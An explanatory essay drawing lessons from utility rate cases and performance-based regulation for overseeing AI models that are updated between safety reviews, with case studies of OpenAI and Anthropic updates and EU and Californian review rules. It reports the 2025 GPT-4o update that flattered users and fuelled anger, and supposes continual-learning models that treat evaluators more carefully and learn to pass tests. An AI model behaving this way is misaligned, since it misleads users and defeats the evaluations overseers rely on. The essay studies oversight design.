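# Overseeing frequently updated AI models: lessons from performance-based utility regulation

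## Utility rate cases, performance-based regulation and the problem of fast AI updates

A safety review tests one version of an AI model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Meanwhile, the developer (the company that trains and releases the model) keeps changing it by retraining it, rewriting the standing instructions that steer it, and adjusting the filters around it. Some of these updates come only days or weeks apart. A thorough review can take longer than that, so by the time it ends, many people may be using a version that nobody has reviewed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a further concern about continual learning, in which a model's weights (the numbers set by training) keep changing. Researchers are working on this, and if they succeed, "the model" may no longer be a fixed object that a rule can refer to.

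Utility regulators have long faced a problem similar to the one posed by frequent AI updates. For most of the twentieth century, American regulators set electricity prices by examining a company's costs in a formal proceeding, but those costs began to diverge from the findings as soon as the proceeding ended. From the 1980s, many regulators, first in Britain and then more slowly in the United States, moved part of the way to performance-based regulation, which ties a company's reward or freedom to measured results rather than to its costs or methods. They did this mainly to control costs and improve incentives. Any lesson for AI has to account for the fact that a kilowatt-hour was the same product in 1995 as in 1985, while an AI model can change every week.

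### How a rate case sets prices

An electricity network costs a lot to build but little to extend to one more customer, so a second network in the same streets would mostly be a waste. Governments therefore tend to give one company the exclusive right to serve an area, require it to serve everyone there, and have a regulator set its prices. American regulators have traditionally used cost-of-service regulation, setting prices to cover the company's approved costs plus an allowed return on its investment.

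The regulator sets those prices in a proceeding called a rate case. *Performance-Based Regulation Report* (Crowley, McLeod and colleagues, 2025), a study for Indiana's utility regulator, describes the usual steps. The company files a request for new prices with supporting documents. The parties then exchange information, and consumer groups and others who have joined the case examine the company's figures. Public hearings follow, expert witnesses testify and are cross-examined, and the commissioners deliberate and issue an order. In most places the company decides when to file, but in Indiana it must wait 15 months between requests to raise its basic prices, and the regulator must review those prices at least once every four years.

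The case turns on one number, the revenue requirement, which is the money the company needs to collect from its customers in a year:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs cover wages, fuel, materials and repairs. Depreciation spreads the price of an asset over the years of its use. The rate base is roughly the book value of the plant in service minus accumulated depreciation. The allowed return is the percentage the company may earn on the rate base to pay its lenders and shareholders.

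Suppose an invented company has operating costs of $400 million, depreciation of $100 million, taxes of $50 million and a rate base of $2 billion. The regulator allows a return of 7% on the rate base, or $140 million, so the revenue requirement is $690 million. If the company sells 6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the average price is 11.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Much of the argument in a real case is about what belongs in each term. Commissioners may disallow spending they consider imprudent. The allowed return is often the most bitterly contested item, because even a tenth of a percentage point is worth $2 million a year in this example.

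All of these figures describe a single "test year". Indiana lets the company choose a recent twelve months, a forecast twelve months or a mixture of the two. At best, the order is accurate for that year, and the company's finances start to diverge from it the day after. In much the same way, a safety review is at best accurate for the version of the model that the reviewers tested, and becomes less so as the model is updated.

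### Regulatory lag and the incentive to overinvest

Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a utility's costs and the change in its prices. Suppose the invented company finds a way to cut its annual operating costs by $20 million just after the order. Its prices stay the same until the next rate case, so it keeps $20 million a year, before tax, until then. If the next case is four years away, the company keeps $80 million in total. The regulator then sets prices using the lower costs, and customers get the benefit. If the company made the same saving one year before the next case, it would keep only $20 million. With a rate case every year, it would have little reason to look for savings.

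This is why some economists regard lag as useful. Joskow, an economist who surveyed American electricity regulation in 2024, quotes Alfred Kahn's view that lag is "not… a deplorable imperfection of regulation but… a positive advantage", because a company under frozen prices pays for its own mistakes and profits from its own good work. For long periods, American regulation consisted mostly of lag. Joskow's earlier research found that about a third of utilities had no formal rate review between 1958 and 1972, and another third had only one. Nobody planned this. Companies filed for new prices only when inflation, interest rates or new construction had reduced their earnings.

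Some regulators, mostly in the American South, have adopted formula rates, which adjust prices every year to match what the company actually spent. Critics of Alabama Power's formula pointed out that, as of 2013, the company had not faced a formal contested hearing in 30 years. Its prices followed its costs closely enough, but it had almost no pressure to keep those costs down. Joskow considers such plans worse for efficiency in practice than ordinary cost-of-service regulation. Faster paperwork alone may not fix the AI problem either, because a developer could submit a current filing with every update and still face no scrutiny.

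The formula has another weakness in its last term. A company earns a return on its rate base but only recovers its operating costs. Suppose the invented company needs more capacity in one district. It can build a substation for $100 million, which adds $7 million to its allowed return in the first year, or pay a contractor to reduce peak demand, for fees worth $80 million in today's money over the life of the substation. Customers would be better off with the contractor. But if the company can raise capital at 6%, the substation earns its investors about $1 million above the cost of capital in the first year, while hiring the contractor earns them nothing.

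Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson theorized in a 1962 article that a company whose allowed return exceeds its true cost of capital will tend to use too much capital. More than two decades later, Rothwell and Eastman's *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return* still described the thesis as controversial, and the evidence may still not be settled. Earlier tests had differed in their methods and results, and almost all had used the return that companies actually earned as a stand-in for the return that regulators allowed. More recent work uses rate-case data directly. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) found that American regulators allow returns on shareholders' money well above several benchmarks for the cost of capital, and that a return one percentage point higher is associated with 2% to 4% more capital assets. This is consistent with the theory,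 but it doesn't establish that the extra assets were useless to customers, which is harder to measure.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis also found that companies choose when to file. Allowed returns rise fairly quickly when the cost of capital goes up and fall more slowly when it goes down. Lag therefore favors the company when it controls the timing, which is one argument for dates that neither side can move.

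### Britain's price caps and the American plans

Britain had no established system of its own for regulating private utilities when its government decided in 1982 to sell British Telecom (BT), the state telephone company. The government needed a way to restrain a private monopoly. Officials proposed limiting BT's rate of return and reassessing the limit every five years. Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, cited American problems with that method and wanted a levy on profits instead. The minister asked the economist Stephen Littlechild to judge between the two proposals.

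Littlechild (2024), in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, recalls that his first draft recommended neither. With about a week left, he wrote up a third idea, which was to let BT's prices rise each year by no more than inflation minus a fixed percentage. He had adapted it from an abandoned plan for a BT bond. A minister presented the recommendation to the House of Commons in February 1983, with a term of five years (Hansard, 1983). The cap was attractive because BT would keep whatever it saved during the term, and the regulator would have little to do except check the prices. Littlechild also expected the cap to be temporary, needed only to restrain prices until competitors arrived.

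Although competition came to telephones, it was never likely to come to water pipes or local power lines. The government capped prices in those industries too as it sold them, along with gas and airports. Where competition was unlikely, the caps had to be permanent, so regulators had to keep setting new ones. *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* (Green, 1997) describes how BT's regulator did this in 1988. His staff built a financial model of the company and chose the cap that would bring its return down to its cost of capital by the end of the next period. This is quite close to what an American commission does in a rate case, except that the review came on a fixed date and the regulator could disregard costs he thought excessive.

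The first price caps for electricity and water were far too generous because the government had underestimated how much the companies could save, and their profits caused a public row in the 1990s. Littlechild was the electricity regulator by then. According to his later account, the newspapers wanted him to control profits directly, the American approach his price cap was meant to avoid.

In the United States, William Baumol had proposed nearly the same formula in 1982, for a different reason. Inflation in the 1970s had left prices outdated between rate cases and forced companies to file more often, and Baumol wanted an automatic adjustment to reduce the work for everyone. His motive is the closest in this history to the AI problem, because he was responding to a review process that could not keep up. Electricity regulators were slow to adopt the idea, although California began using multi-year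 rate plans in the early 1980s and New York followed in the early 1990s. The plans appealed to both states partly because they reduced the workload. With three large companies on a three-year cycle, California could hear one big case a year.

Joskow mentions a filing that put the number of states with some form of performance-based regulation at 39, but he could find only about a dozen that operated a comprehensive plan or were preparing one. States usually adopt one component, get used to it and then add another. The term "performance-based" is itself diplomatic. A few regulators told Joskow that it sounded strict, whereas "incentive regulation" sounded like a gift to the companies.

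Joskow attributes the growing interest in performance-based regulation, especially since about 2015, to changes in what states expect of distribution companies. Besides supplying reliable power cheaply, the companies must now connect rooftop solar panels, support charging stations for electric cars, run energy-saving programmes and buy clean power from others. They typically recovered the cost of these new duties without earning a profit on them, so they had little reason to do them well. Rate cases were also becoming more frequent, and most state commissions are small. Hawaii, which adopted one of the most complete plans in the country in 2020, has a permanent commission staff of 68. Joskow leaves open whether performance-based regulation reduces the work of regulation. Crowley and colleagues note that the change can bring extensive new filing requirements, and that it saves work only if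 rate cases end up further apart than before.

Some states have revisited their decisions on performance-based regulation. Maine's regulator put the state's largest electricity company on multi-year plans from 1995 to 2013, was dissatisfied with its performance and returned to traditional rate cases, then approved a new two-year plan in 2023. Joskow listed Michigan among the states that had considered multi-year plans and decided against them. Trabish (2026), in *Affordability concerns drive momentum for performance-based ratemaking*, reports that Michigan is again among the states weighing changes to rate cases and utility profits, now under pressure from high bills.

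The plans differ a good deal, but most draw on the same five parts:

- Fixed terms: the regulator settles for several years, commonly three to five, how prices or revenue may move without a new rate case.
- Metrics: the company reports results that customers care about, such as minutes of power outage or the number of complaints.
- Rewards: a performance incentive mechanism pays or charges the company according to its score on a metric, though some states only publish the scores.
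- Resets: at the end of the term the regulator examines the company's costs again and sets new targets and allowed revenue.
- Checks: regulators and outside parties scrutinise the company's plans and figures, and clauses known as reopeners let the regulator change the terms early if a stated event occurs.

Performance-based regulation did not replace the rate case. In 2022, Massachusetts revised the plan for NSTAR, which serves the Boston area, in a 550-page order. A little over 100 pages dealt with the performance plan, and the rest were traditional cost-of-service analysis to set the starting revenue. Joskow concludes that the two systems complement each other. If the parallel with AI holds at all, measuring outcomes between thorough safety reviews could help to space out and direct those reviews, but would be a poor reason to stop doing them.

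The evidence that the plans work is encouraging, but there is less of it than their popularity might suggest. In Britain, the prices and costs of electricity distribution fell under the caps while investment and service quality rose. But the companies had just left state ownership with plenty of waste to cut, and Joskow considers it unknown how much of the improvement came from the regulation. Crowley and colleagues cite research that found productivity in British distribution grew about 1% a year between 1990 and 2019 and attributed part of that growth to the regulatory system. They also cite a comparison, co-written by Crowley, which found that prices rose more slowly for customers in Ontario and Alberta under caps than for customers of similar American companies under traditional regulation. Most of this research covers companies that only distribute power. Indiana's companies also generate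 it, which involves large and irregular investments, and the consultants recommended that the state let companies volunteer for plans based on forecast costs and not adopt pure price caps for now.

### Slow regulators and fast products

Utility regulation is a standard example of rules that change too slowly for the technology they govern. In *The Invisible Price Tag of Yesterday’s Regulation* (Knowledge Problem, 2025), the economist Lynne Kiesling complains of "rate-case latency", meaning that the rate-case cycle takes years while the software that coordinates home batteries and other small power sources as a single power plant may change weekly. She adds that a transformer enters the rate base more easily than software does, so the overinvestment problem and the speed problem reinforce each other. DiGangi (2026), in *California PUC to revise general rate case plan around transparency goals*,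 reports that California is only now revising a rate-case procedure that it last updated comprehensively in 2007.

Kiesling's remedies include paying companies for measured performance, and she points to Hawaii's multi-year plan. A plan that runs for five years is no quicker than a rate case, but fewer decisions have to wait for the regulator. During the term, the company can change its software every week without asking, and the regulator checks whether the power stayed on. This feature has the most obvious appeal for AI, because a supervisor cannot realistically approve every update beforehand but might be able to monitor what happens to users.

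Lag is less appealing for AI because the developer may not suffer the consequences of a bad decision made between reviews. Kahn's defence of lag assumed that the company would, because waste under frozen prices reduces its own profits. An AI developer that makes its model less safe between reviews may lose nothing while other people are harmed, and may even gain if the change also makes the model more pleasant to use. Once prices stopped following costs, utilities already had an incentive to avoid waste, but a safety regulator would have to create an incentive for safety. It would also have to do so without the power to set prices, since no regulator sets the price of an AI model and it is far from clear that developers resemble monopolies.

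Comparisons between AI and electricity are common, but few concern the oversight of frequently updated models. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) focuses on access and pricing. It treats the running of AI models as a scarce resource like power, and borrows from smart grids the idea of scheduling and rationing use at busy times so that rich users don't crowd out everyone else. A 2026 essay in the magazine *Resources* draws four lessons for AI from energy and climate policy: act against catastrophic risks even when they are improbable, give local communities a share of the benefits from data centres, put some of the profits into a public fund, and plan for lost jobs. The essay calls for guardrails on the release of powerful models but doesn't discuss how to supervise a model that keeps changing after release. Kiesling describes the problem of weekly updates and a slow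 regulator, but only for the electricity grid.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues for regulating the company rather than the model. One reason it gives is that rules with thresholds for individual models failed to cover the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from training after the main training run. The paper doesn't use the utility comparison, but utility commissions have always regulated companies this way. They license and supervise a company whose wires, power stations and software change constantly, and they review it periodically in rate cases.

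## How a deployed model changes between safety reviews

A developer can replace most parts of an AI product without renaming it. An answer from ChatGPT depends mainly on the model's weights, but also on the system prompt (standing instructions that OpenAI, its developer, puts before every conversation), how long the model may reason before replying, which of several models receives the question, and the tools, stored memories and safety filters around it. Evaluators test one combination of these parts. After an update, people outside the company often can't tell whether the results still hold or hold only for some purposes.

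### What can change

The right-hand column of this table is a judgment based on how each part works, not a measured result.

| Part | Can an outsider see the change? | Does an old evaluation still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, after further training | Only if the developer announces it or labels versions by date | Not safely, since training can alter any behavior |
| System prompt | Only if the developer announces or publishes it | Probably for dangerous knowledge, less so for tone and refusals |
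| Thinking time | Partly, from faster or slower replies | Only for a similar amount of thinking |
| Routing between models | Sometimes, if the product names the model in use | Only if evaluators tested every model that might answer |
| Tools | Usually, because developers advertise them | Not for tasks that the new tool makes possible |
| Memory | Users can see their own but not other people's | Only for users with little stored |
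| Safeguards | Partly, from what the product refuses | For the bare model, but not for the product as sold |

Programmers who use a model through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software use it, can sometimes keep the same weights, because many APIs accept a dated version name. In January 2026, OpenAI switched the name of a small voice model to a newer version, and OpenAI's *Changelog* gave the dated name of the old one for anyone who still needed it. People who use the ChatGPT app have less control, and the name on the screen may not show that a model has changed. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on August 6 that the model would become more reliable with facts in ordinary chats, but its name stayed the same. According to 9to5Mac, the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in two other products, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex, did not change. Evaluators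 reporting on "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore had to specify the product as well from that date.

A model can also change while its name and training stay the same. On September 25, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the models handled image inputs and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. When it fixed a similar fault in GPT-5.4 in March, it told customers they didn't need to do anything.

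Changes to thinking time are harder to judge than changes to the system prompt, because extra thinking makes models more capable, while a rewritten prompt is unlikely to teach a model chemistry. In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* reported that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category they tried. The company referred readers to its existing report on o3 for safety details, because the underlying model was the same. But if longer thinking improves a model's mathematics and programming, it may also improve its performance on dangerous tasks, so the old report is adequate only if the testers gave o3 a similar amount of time.

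Routing can make it unclear which model a person is talking to. In 2025 OpenAI used an automatic router to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models. That October it retrained the faster GPT-5 Instant for such conversations and began sending some of them to that model instead. In March 2026 it gave paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, which did not appear in the menu. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, lets customers choose to have another model answer when a safety filter on Claude Fable 5 blocks a request, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. An evaluator could test each of these models thoroughly and still not know which one will answer a given user.

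When a model gets new tools, its mistakes can lead to bad actions as well as bad advice. Until July 2026, Claude's connection to Microsoft 365 let it search and read a user's email. Anthropic's *Release notes* then announced that Claude could also send messages and change calendars if an administrator agreed. An earlier test of Claude's writing would not have covered these actions. Some tool updates make a product safer. In October, Anthropic limited one of its web tools to URLs that had already appeared in the session, which makes it harder for an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to leak data.

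Memory makes the product slightly different for each user. Since July 10, Anthropic has had Claude read and update individual notes about a user during conversations, in place of a daily summary. A more experimental feature called Dreams reorganizes an agent's notes by merging duplicates and replacing stale entries. Neither feature changes the model's weights. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that stored memories had in some cases made its model more inclined to flatter, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. An evaluator who opens a new account for each test would miss any effect of stored memories.

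### How often developers make changes

The two companies' release notes for programmers give a rough measure of the pace. In the table below, a "new model" is any model, including voice and image models, that first appears in those notes. A "changed model" is one that kept its name or place in the product but began to give different output. Price cuts, speed improvements and new tools don't count.

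| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | January 9 to November 5 | January 5 to November 9 |
| Dates with a new model | 21 | 13 |
| Dates with a changed model | 12 | 1 |
| Average gap between these dates | 9 days | 21 days |

OpenAI released general-purpose or coding models on only ten of its 21 dates with new models. On eight of its 12 dates with changed models, it replaced or updated the everyday ChatGPT model that it offers to programmers. On three others it repaired image handling, and on one it pointed several audio and video model names to newer versions. Anthropic's only date with changed models is November 3, when it listed three older models among those whose text carries a hidden watermark. Anthropic didn't announce in its notes that it had retrained any model that kept its name. It did make frequent changes around its models, giving existing ones new or altered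 tools, longer inputs, memory, or ways of working together on at least eleven other dates.

These figures describe whole product lines, and any one model changes more slowly. The everyday ChatGPT model is the best one to follow because OpenAI logged it under similar names. It appears in the log on eight dates from February 10 to October 7, with gaps of 13 to 62 days and an average gap of 34 days. It therefore changed closer to monthly than weekly.

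That count excludes changes to the parts around the model, which can be more frequent. Between January 10 and February 10, OpenAI made five dated changes to the GPT-5.2 models in ChatGPT: three to thinking time, one to the system prompt, and one to the style and quality of responses. Only the last appears in the notes for programmers. The notes on ChatGPT's models, with entries up to August 18, also leave out three of the seven changes to the everyday model that the company had announced to programmers by then. An outside supervisor who relied on either list alone would have an incomplete history.

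Narrower products can change even faster. Wilf-Townsend (2025) mentions in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that the company Cursor makes several updates a day to its Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types. For a large chatbot, weekly updates are a fair assumption if changes to any part of the system count, but too frequent if only changes to the weights count.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

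The best-documented case of an update that went wrong involved sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. By the time OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the case, the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since putting the model into ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, staff typically tested many small training changes separately, combined those that seemed to help, and evaluated the result.

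OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. During the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's trial responses with several "reward signals" and adjusts the weights toward responses that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes favor responses that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

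The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. The offline tests, which use prepared questions and no real users, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test to compare users' reactions to the new and old versions, and the small number of users given the new version seemed to like it.

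Staff who specialize in model behavior also talked to the new version. Some reported that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before, and its published rules for the model discouraged sycophancy, but its launch process did not include a test for it. The company weighed a few experts' unease against good results and released the update because the trial users had responded well.

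The rest took about a week:

- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI begins the rollout.
- Friday, April 25: The rollout is complete. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company promises better problem-solving in science and mathematics and better timing in saving memories.
- Saturday and Sunday: Staff watch early use and feedback. By Sunday it is clear to them that the model is not behaving as they intended. It flatters users, but it also validates their doubts, fuels their anger and encourages impulsive acts.
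- Sunday night, April 27: OpenAI changes the system prompt to limit the damage quickly.
- Monday, April 28: It starts to restore the previous version, which takes around 24 hours because staff want to avoid causing new faults.
- Friday, May 2: It publishes the full account.

The company detected the problem about three days after the rollout began and took about two more days to return to the old version. That response was quick by most standards, and faster than a rate case could be. But the rollout had taken only two days, so most of the exposure came before anyone at the company was sure there was a problem.

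More time might not have helped. OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of them measured it, so running the same tests for six weeks would have produced the same good scores. A longer review by outsiders would have caught the problem only if one of them had thought to look for it or had taken the testers' unease more seriously. The episode is also evidence against reviewing each small change separately and then approving the combination without further review.

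OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a release, add sycophancy tests, consider trials with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Its later record, at least on announcements, is patchy. Several 2026 entries for the everyday ChatGPT model consist of a notice that it has changed and a recommendation to use something else for serious work.

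### The GPT-5.2 thinking-time error

Few people complain much about a change they can't see. In January 2026, ChatGPT users could choose among several thinking levels for GPT-5.2 Thinking, including Light, Standard and Extended. On January 10, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for Light and Standard because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. In the same update, it reduced Extended by mistake. It reduced Standard slightly more on February 3, then restored Extended to its earlier level and disclosed the error on February 4.

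The mistake lasted 25 days, compared with about five for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. During that time, people who had chosen more thinking got less of it, though the model's name and the setting's label stayed the same. They might have noticed faster replies, but replies vary in length anyway.

Nothing suggests that the error hurt anyone, but it matters for safety reviews because a setting of this kind can affect how carefully a model handles a difficult conversation. In 2025, OpenAI routed distressed users to models that think for longer, presumably because it expected better answers from them. If evaluators had tested GPT-5.2 on Extended in December, their results would have described a setting that users could not select for most of January, and the evaluators could not have known this until February 4.

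How quickly a change is detected depends heavily on what changed. Users noticed GPT-4o's new personality over a weekend. An automated monitor caught a faulty version of another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in less than a week in June 2025. A quiet reduction in effort took more than three weeks to correct, and a gradual loss of caution on a rare and dangerous topic might take even longer.

### Models that learn while people use them

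Someone at the developer decided to make each of these updates, and each had a date and separated one version from the next. With continual learning, a model would change without such discrete updates.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant to compare frozen models with ones that learn continually. Today a developer trains the assistant, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it. The assistant then learns nothing from its users, although the developer may collect their feedback and train a successor. With continual learning, the weights shift a little whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. Six months later, the assistant's weights differ from those that evaluators tested, even though nobody has released an update.

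A deployed model's behavior could drift without any attack or bad intention. Legitimate discussions with security researchers might make it better at exploiting software flaws. Users who object to a refusal often have a good reason for their request, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction would gradually refuse less. It might also learn to recognize evaluators by their formal, systematic questions and be more careful with them than with other users.

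Neural networks also tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new things, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so new learning could erase that habit too. The main difference from the memory features in today's products is that a user or developer can delete a stored note that causes trouble, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from a model's weights.

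The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model tested constantly would also learn from the tests, and might learn to pass them without becoming safer. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, but that copy would start to go out of date as soon as they made it. Utility commissioners can at least name the test year that their figures describe, and examining a utility's costs doesn't change them.

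Some of the learning could also happen in individual users' copies of the model. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, notes that there would then be at least as many models as users. A pharmaceutical company might improve its copy's knowledge of dangerous biology through its ordinary work. If customers make some of the important changes, supervising the developer as commissions supervise utilities will not cover all of them.

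None of this was happening on a large scale at the start of 2026. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that learns from everyday use. In January, the Oxford article put continual learning at scale "pretty far" off by the standards of AI timelines. OpenAI and Anthropic announced no such model in their release notes for programmers up to early November 2026. They did announce more memory, which changes a product's behavior through stored text and leaves the weights unchanged. The release notes are weak evidence about what the companies are testing internally, but for now evaluators have a fixed set of weights to examine if the developer gives them access.

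### A six-week review of a model that changes every week

Suppose an outside team needs six weeks to review a chatbot, and the developer updates some part of it every Monday. The team starts the day version 1 comes out.

| Day | Version in use | What the reviewers are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Setting up access and choosing tests |
| 7 | 2 | Starting tests of dangerous abilities on version 1 |
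| 14 | 3 | Trying to get around version 1's safeguards |
| 21 | 4 | Repeating doubtful results on version 1 |
| 28 | 5 | Analyzing the results |
| 35 | 6 | Sending a draft to the developer for corrections |
| 42 | 7 | Delivering the report on version 1 |

Version 1 left service on day 7, five weeks before the report. If the chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, 350 million of the 420 million conversations during the review were with versions that nobody outside the company had examined. If the report describes a serious fault, the developer may have removed it by accident on day 14 or made it worse on day 28, and the reviewers can't tell which without testing again. If they start on version 7 immediately, they will finish as version 13 comes out. In a year they could complete eight reviews, each of a version that had been in use for one week.

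A real model would have been only slightly easier to keep up with. OpenAI replaced or updated its everyday ChatGPT model on eight dates in 2026. If a fresh team had begun a six-week review each time, four of the first seven versions would have been replaced or updated before their reports were ready. The other three reports would have been ready eight days, one day and twenty days before the next change. Over the 239 days from February 10 to October 7, users would have had a fully reviewed version for 29 days, or 12% of the time.

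An outdated report still has some value, because most weekly updates are small and most findings probably survive them. How much value depends on the chance that each update leaves the report's main findings intact, which nobody knows. If that chance is 95% and the updates are independent of one another, the chance that the findings survive six updates is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. At 99% per update it is about 94%, and at 80% it is only 26%. A developer that only adjusts its chatbot's tone might be near the top of that range. But the GPT-4o update was supposed to be fairly subtle, which is a reason not to accept the developer's own estimate without checking it.

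The developer could instead hold back every version until its review was finished. With weekly updates and six-week reviews, six review teams would have to work at once, and each improvement or repair would reach users six weeks late. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have gone back to the earlier GPT-4o if that version had passed its review, but it could not have used the new system prompt that its staff wrote that Sunday night.

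## Deciding which updates need a new review

If a model is updated weekly and each full review takes six weeks, a review team can keep up only if no more than about one update in six needs a full review. Someone therefore has to decide which updates need one. A review trigger is a stated condition that, when an update meets it, requires reviewers to examine the model again before or soon after release.

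For a trigger to work, the developer has to notice and record a change, someone has to classify it, and the classification has to lead to a response, such as a quick test or a full review. Updates can go unreviewed because nobody logged them or because the person classifying them was too optimistic. A trigger can also be too sensitive, so that reviewers spend too much time on harmless changes and rush the rest.

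American power companies could usually choose when to file a rate case, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that the timing favored them. AI developers could benefit in a similar way, because under most current AI rules they decide whether their own updates are important enough to review.

### The EU's test of material change

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a group the European Commission describes as a small number of providers of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how those developers can meet the safety and security duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since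 August 2026.

Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report. The report includes the developer's reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, covering at least weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. Samwald and colleagues' examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses of the model, serious incidents and near misses. Better test methods can also be a reason to update the report, even if the model hasn't changed.

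The deadlines depend on the kind of event:

- If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that meets the test, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change.
- If it learns of a problem in some other way, it has "a reasonable amount of time".
- Once it has confirmed an updated report, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. The AI Office can tolerate a delay of up to 15 business days from a developer acting in good faith, if the developer supplies an interim report without delay.
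- For its most capable models, the developer must supply an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions: the model hasn't changed in its abilities, its tendencies or what it has access to; a more capable model is less than a month away; or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

A full assessment need not repeat earlier work that still applies. Between full assessments, the developer must run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points it sets itself, based on factors such as time, computing power and user access. If the results are worrying, it must investigate further. This is a sensible design for a fast-changing product because the lighter tests can run often, with more thorough testing only when there is a reason for it.

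The word "materially" is the weak point, because a developer that considers an update immaterial doesn't write a new report, so the AI Office may never have a classification to dispute. For example, the Model Report must include the system prompt, and GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes checking that the report covers the prompts of all the developer's AI systems that use the model. If the developer rewrites a prompt the next day, the report is out of date, but the developer has to update it only if the change is material.

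This test would have been hard to apply to the two OpenAI cases from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and its tests looked good, so its staff would have had little reason to call the change material before release. It is also debatable whether flattery counts as harmful manipulation, which the Code describes in terms of targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The GPT-5.2 error of January 2026 reduced thinking time, whereas the Code's example is an increase. More importantly, that change to the Extended setting was accidental, so a duty to review deliberate changes before release would not have caught it.

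OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, is looser than the Code in several places. Under the Code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access "have not changed". OpenAI's version requires only that the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and leaves out tendencies and access. Under that wording, a model that had become much more inclined to deceive people, but no more capable, would not clearly need a new six-monthly update. OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether an update is necessary, and says that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests. The confidential version that it must give the AI Office could be stricter.

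### When a model counts as "similarly safe"

The exemption for similarly safe models saves the most work. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) says that a developer using it does not need to have independent outsiders evaluate the model. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act) adds that the developer does not need to publish a summary of the Model Report.

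To use the exemption, the developer first needs a safe reference model. This can be one that has completed the full assessment, with acceptable risks and a report to the AI Office, or one that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to doubt its safety. It then compares the new model with it, separately for each risk, on three conditions:

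1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks of dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

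The developer must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty. These conditions are reasonable for a single comparison, and for a cheaper or smaller model they should save outside evaluators from repeating work with a predictable result.

The conditions are less reassuring over a series of models. Suppose model B is slightly more capable than model A and qualifies as similarly safe. If the developer completes an assessment of B itself, B can serve as the reference for model C, which may again be slightly more capable. The conditions don't require any comparison between C and A. Each developer must still judge each model's risk acceptable, but several small allowances could add up to a large one without an independent evaluator examining any model after A.

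### California and New York

California's rule is simpler and requires less. Governor Newsom approved *SB 53* on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The National Law Review notes that developers may also publish the report at the time of deployment.

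This trigger leads to disclosure, so it doesn't give anyone outside the company time to review the update. The large developers must summarize their own assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, but they don't need anyone's approval to release the model.
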